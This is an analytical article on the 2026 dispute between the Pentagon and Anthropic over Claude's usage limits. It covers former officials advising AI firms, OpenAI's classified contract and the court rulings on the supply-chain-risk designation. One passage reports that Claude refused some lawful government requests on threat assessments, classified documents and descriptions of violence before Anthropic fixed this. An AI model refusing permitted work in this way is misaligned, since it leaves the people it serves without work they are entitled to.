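| Person | Earlier post | Company role | Likeliest main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | NSA director | OpenAI board | Securing systems |
| Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | OpenAI head of national security policy | Shaping policy |
| Caroline Zier | Deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense | OpenAI lead for national security strategic initiatives | Shaping policy |
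| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI senior counselor | Selling to defense agencies |
| Tarun Chhabra | Biden's National Security Council | Anthropic head of national security policy | Shaping policy |
| Chris Liddell | White House official in Trump's first term | Anthropic board | Managing political risk |

OpenAI announced the appointment of former US Army secretary Dan Driscoll on November 2, 2026, and said he would help its teams understand what national security institutions need. He is an Iraq veteran and a former adviser to Vice President JD Vance, according to Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?* The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that he left the Army post after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He can probably tell OpenAI a good deal about what armies buy, but he is unlikely to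 win Hegseth over.

Hiring former officials can also cause political trouble. The Information reports that Anthropic aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staffers. The company then planned to hire a Republican for government relations but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. It later put Liddell on its board after a public quarrel with David Sacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Democrats may object as well. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, 22 of them at OpenAI, and wants a future Democratic administration to keep them out of high-level posts.

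Government has few such people to spare. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, and Sriram Krishnan, one of the president's AI advisers, planned to leave.

### How the talks collapsed

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Most of the early dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

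| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts |
| February 24 | He meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic, and OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
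| March 6 | The Pentagon orders its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 26 | A California judge temporarily blocks a parallel designation under another law |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the March 3 finding |
| August 27 | The California judge sets the parallel designation aside |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the March 3 finding, 2–1 |
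| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Access is the main thing a well-connected adviser can supply, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, already had it. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) describes months of messages between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Amodei then met Hegseth in person three days before the deadline.

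### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials should decide how the military uses AI because they answer to voters and the courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Suppose missiles are approaching a warship faster than its crew can react, and software running on Claude could direct the ship's guns. Under Anthropic's terms, the navy might need to know whether the company considered this a fully autonomous weapon. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same argument about accountability and adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a technology is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm.

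The Pentagon also had practical complaints. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad made officials less sure that the model would work when they needed it. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But a commander could still reasonably fear new ones during a mission, because companies train models to decline certain tasks and nobody can list in advance every request that a model will misread.

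In a November CNBC interview that appears in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic did not let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. He asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The limits he described are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms, or the two sides may never have agreed on how far the prohibitions reached.

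Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. A contract that permits every lawful use would also permit what most people would call mass surveillance, because agencies can legally buy data about Americans' movements and browsing, and an AI system could combine those purchases into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon was calling Claude an urgent danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CNBC reported that the military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

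The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude but a weaker one for forbidding contractors to use it. A mistake in software that a contractor delivers to the army could endanger soldiers. But the ban covers anything a contractor uses in performing a defense contract, and National Law Review says it is unclear whether that includes a payroll or hiring tool. The Pentagon answers that checking each use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

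### OpenAI's classified contract

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier contract for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", the concession that Anthropic refused to make. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, requires testing, review and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it signed,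 so a later, looser policy would not apply. A lawyer could dispute that reading, because the published text gives a date for the directive in the sentence on testing but no date in the sentence on human control.

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on wording. It runs the models in the cloud under its own safety filters and keeps employees with security clearances involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which is true of a drone that has lost its radio link. But a connected drone could take its targets from a model in a data center, so the filters and employees would have to catch that use.

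Three days later the two sides added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, and agreed that the NSA would need a separate contract. These changes addressed much of Anthropic's complaint about surveillance and suggest that the Pentagon would accept some explicit limits as long as the general permission stayed in place.

The deal set off what Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) called a backlash. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and said domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, was among those who defended the contract on social media, according to The Intercept (2026).

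The influence of former officials is clearer in what OpenAI wrote afterward. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that Baker endorsed "appropriate human judgment" in military AI in April. In July the company published principles for its national security work, and OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) credits David Kris, a national security lawyer, with helping to run the process. The phrase "appropriate human judgment" appears throughout the principles and closely follows the Pentagon's directive.

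In February OpenAI said simply that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's July principles do not require a person to approve each action a system takes, and they state that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI considers the two statements consistent, but the second allows more than a reader would expect from the first. This change in wording is the best evidence in the episode for the critics' claim that security veterans change an organization's language. It isn't conclusive, because a company that wanted to keep a Pentagon contract would have had reason to adopt Pentagon vocabulary anyway.

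### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in order to "make a public example" of it.

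The law at issue in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public warnings about AI and broke with it only over the contract.

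In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed beside it, and thought the majority would let the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced terms officials disliked. As National Law Review points out, a software company could now qualify as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying its bills or push out an update.

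Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they make Anthropic's request seem more likely to succeed than most.

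Many national security veterans took Anthropic's side. The docket lists briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former senior security officials, and from a group that included Saif Khan, who had worked on the chip controls. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined the request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, so they still used race framing, but to defend a company's right to refuse the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute says its brief was the only one supporting the government in the Washington case.

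### The export controls of June 2026

While the lawsuits continued, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic had long supported similar controls on chips for China.

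The two disputes rested on nearly opposite complaints. The Pentagon said Anthropic's models might refuse to do enough for the military, while the export controls were based on the view that the models were too capable to let foreigners use freely. Both complaints can be true of one company, and together they show that a government can find many reasons to intervene once it regards a product as a security matter.

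Officials disagreed about the response. Axios reported that the June dispute had deepened a quarrel between Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross reportedly thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent thought Cairncross had moved too slowly. A former official who understood such rivalries could have told Anthropic whom to approach, but there is no public evidence that one did.

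### What the advisers changed

Anthropic's advisers did not prevent the designation. Hegseth issued his formal finding a week after meeting Amodei, although the company's council included a former head of the same department. The advisers may have softened the government's position in private conversations, which leave no public record, but other causes explain the visible improvements. Judge Lin removed the parallel designation. By May the White House was moving closer to Anthropic because its best models were "too powerful to ignore", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Michael himself treated the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate, government-wide matter. Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after the defeat in September.

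Each company's willingness to accept the government's demands explains the outcomes better than the connections of the former officials advising it. Anthropic rejected the government's central demand in February and lost its military business. It accepted security commitments in June, and the controls ended. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and got a contract. These are only three cases, and the demands differed. Anthropic already wanted strong security but did not want to drop its limits.

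OpenAI also could not talk Pentagon leaders out of a decision they cared about, even though it was in favor with the government and had a former NSA director on its board. It told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic, its competitor, and asked officials to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle the dispute. Hegseth issued his finding days later.

Former officials were probably most useful to OpenAI in drafting. Someone who has worked with Directive 3000.09 knows how to express a limit in words that the Pentagon already accepts. That skill may have helped OpenAI get some restrictions into a contract that Hegseth would allow. But such wording can also weaken a limit, as in the July principles, where a flat prohibition became a standard of judgment.

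The Anthropic case fits securitization theory closely. Hegseth named a threat to national security, called it urgent, and used that claim to act before giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. One court accepted the measure and another rejected a parallel one. But the threat he named was an American company's contract terms. No safety institute or recruited veteran had asked for the measure, and many veterans opposed it.

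Anthropic made itself easier to punish by working closely with the military. A supplier on classified networks has more to lose from exclusion than a company that never sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic's own arguments also made the government's position more natural. If AI will determine which countries are powerful, as Amodei has argued, officials will hesitate to let a supplier veto their use of it. Amodei can reply that a democracy should arm itself against rivals and still accept limits on spying on its own citizens. That position is consistent, but it requires security agencies to accept limits set by a supplier that has told them how much they need its product.

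The military also depended on Anthropic. It kept using Claude after announcing its removal, and the Air Force soon suspended its own order to contractors. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Yet its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on November 19, the day it listed them. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its customers were elsewhere, while a start-up that depended on defense contracts would have had much less choice.
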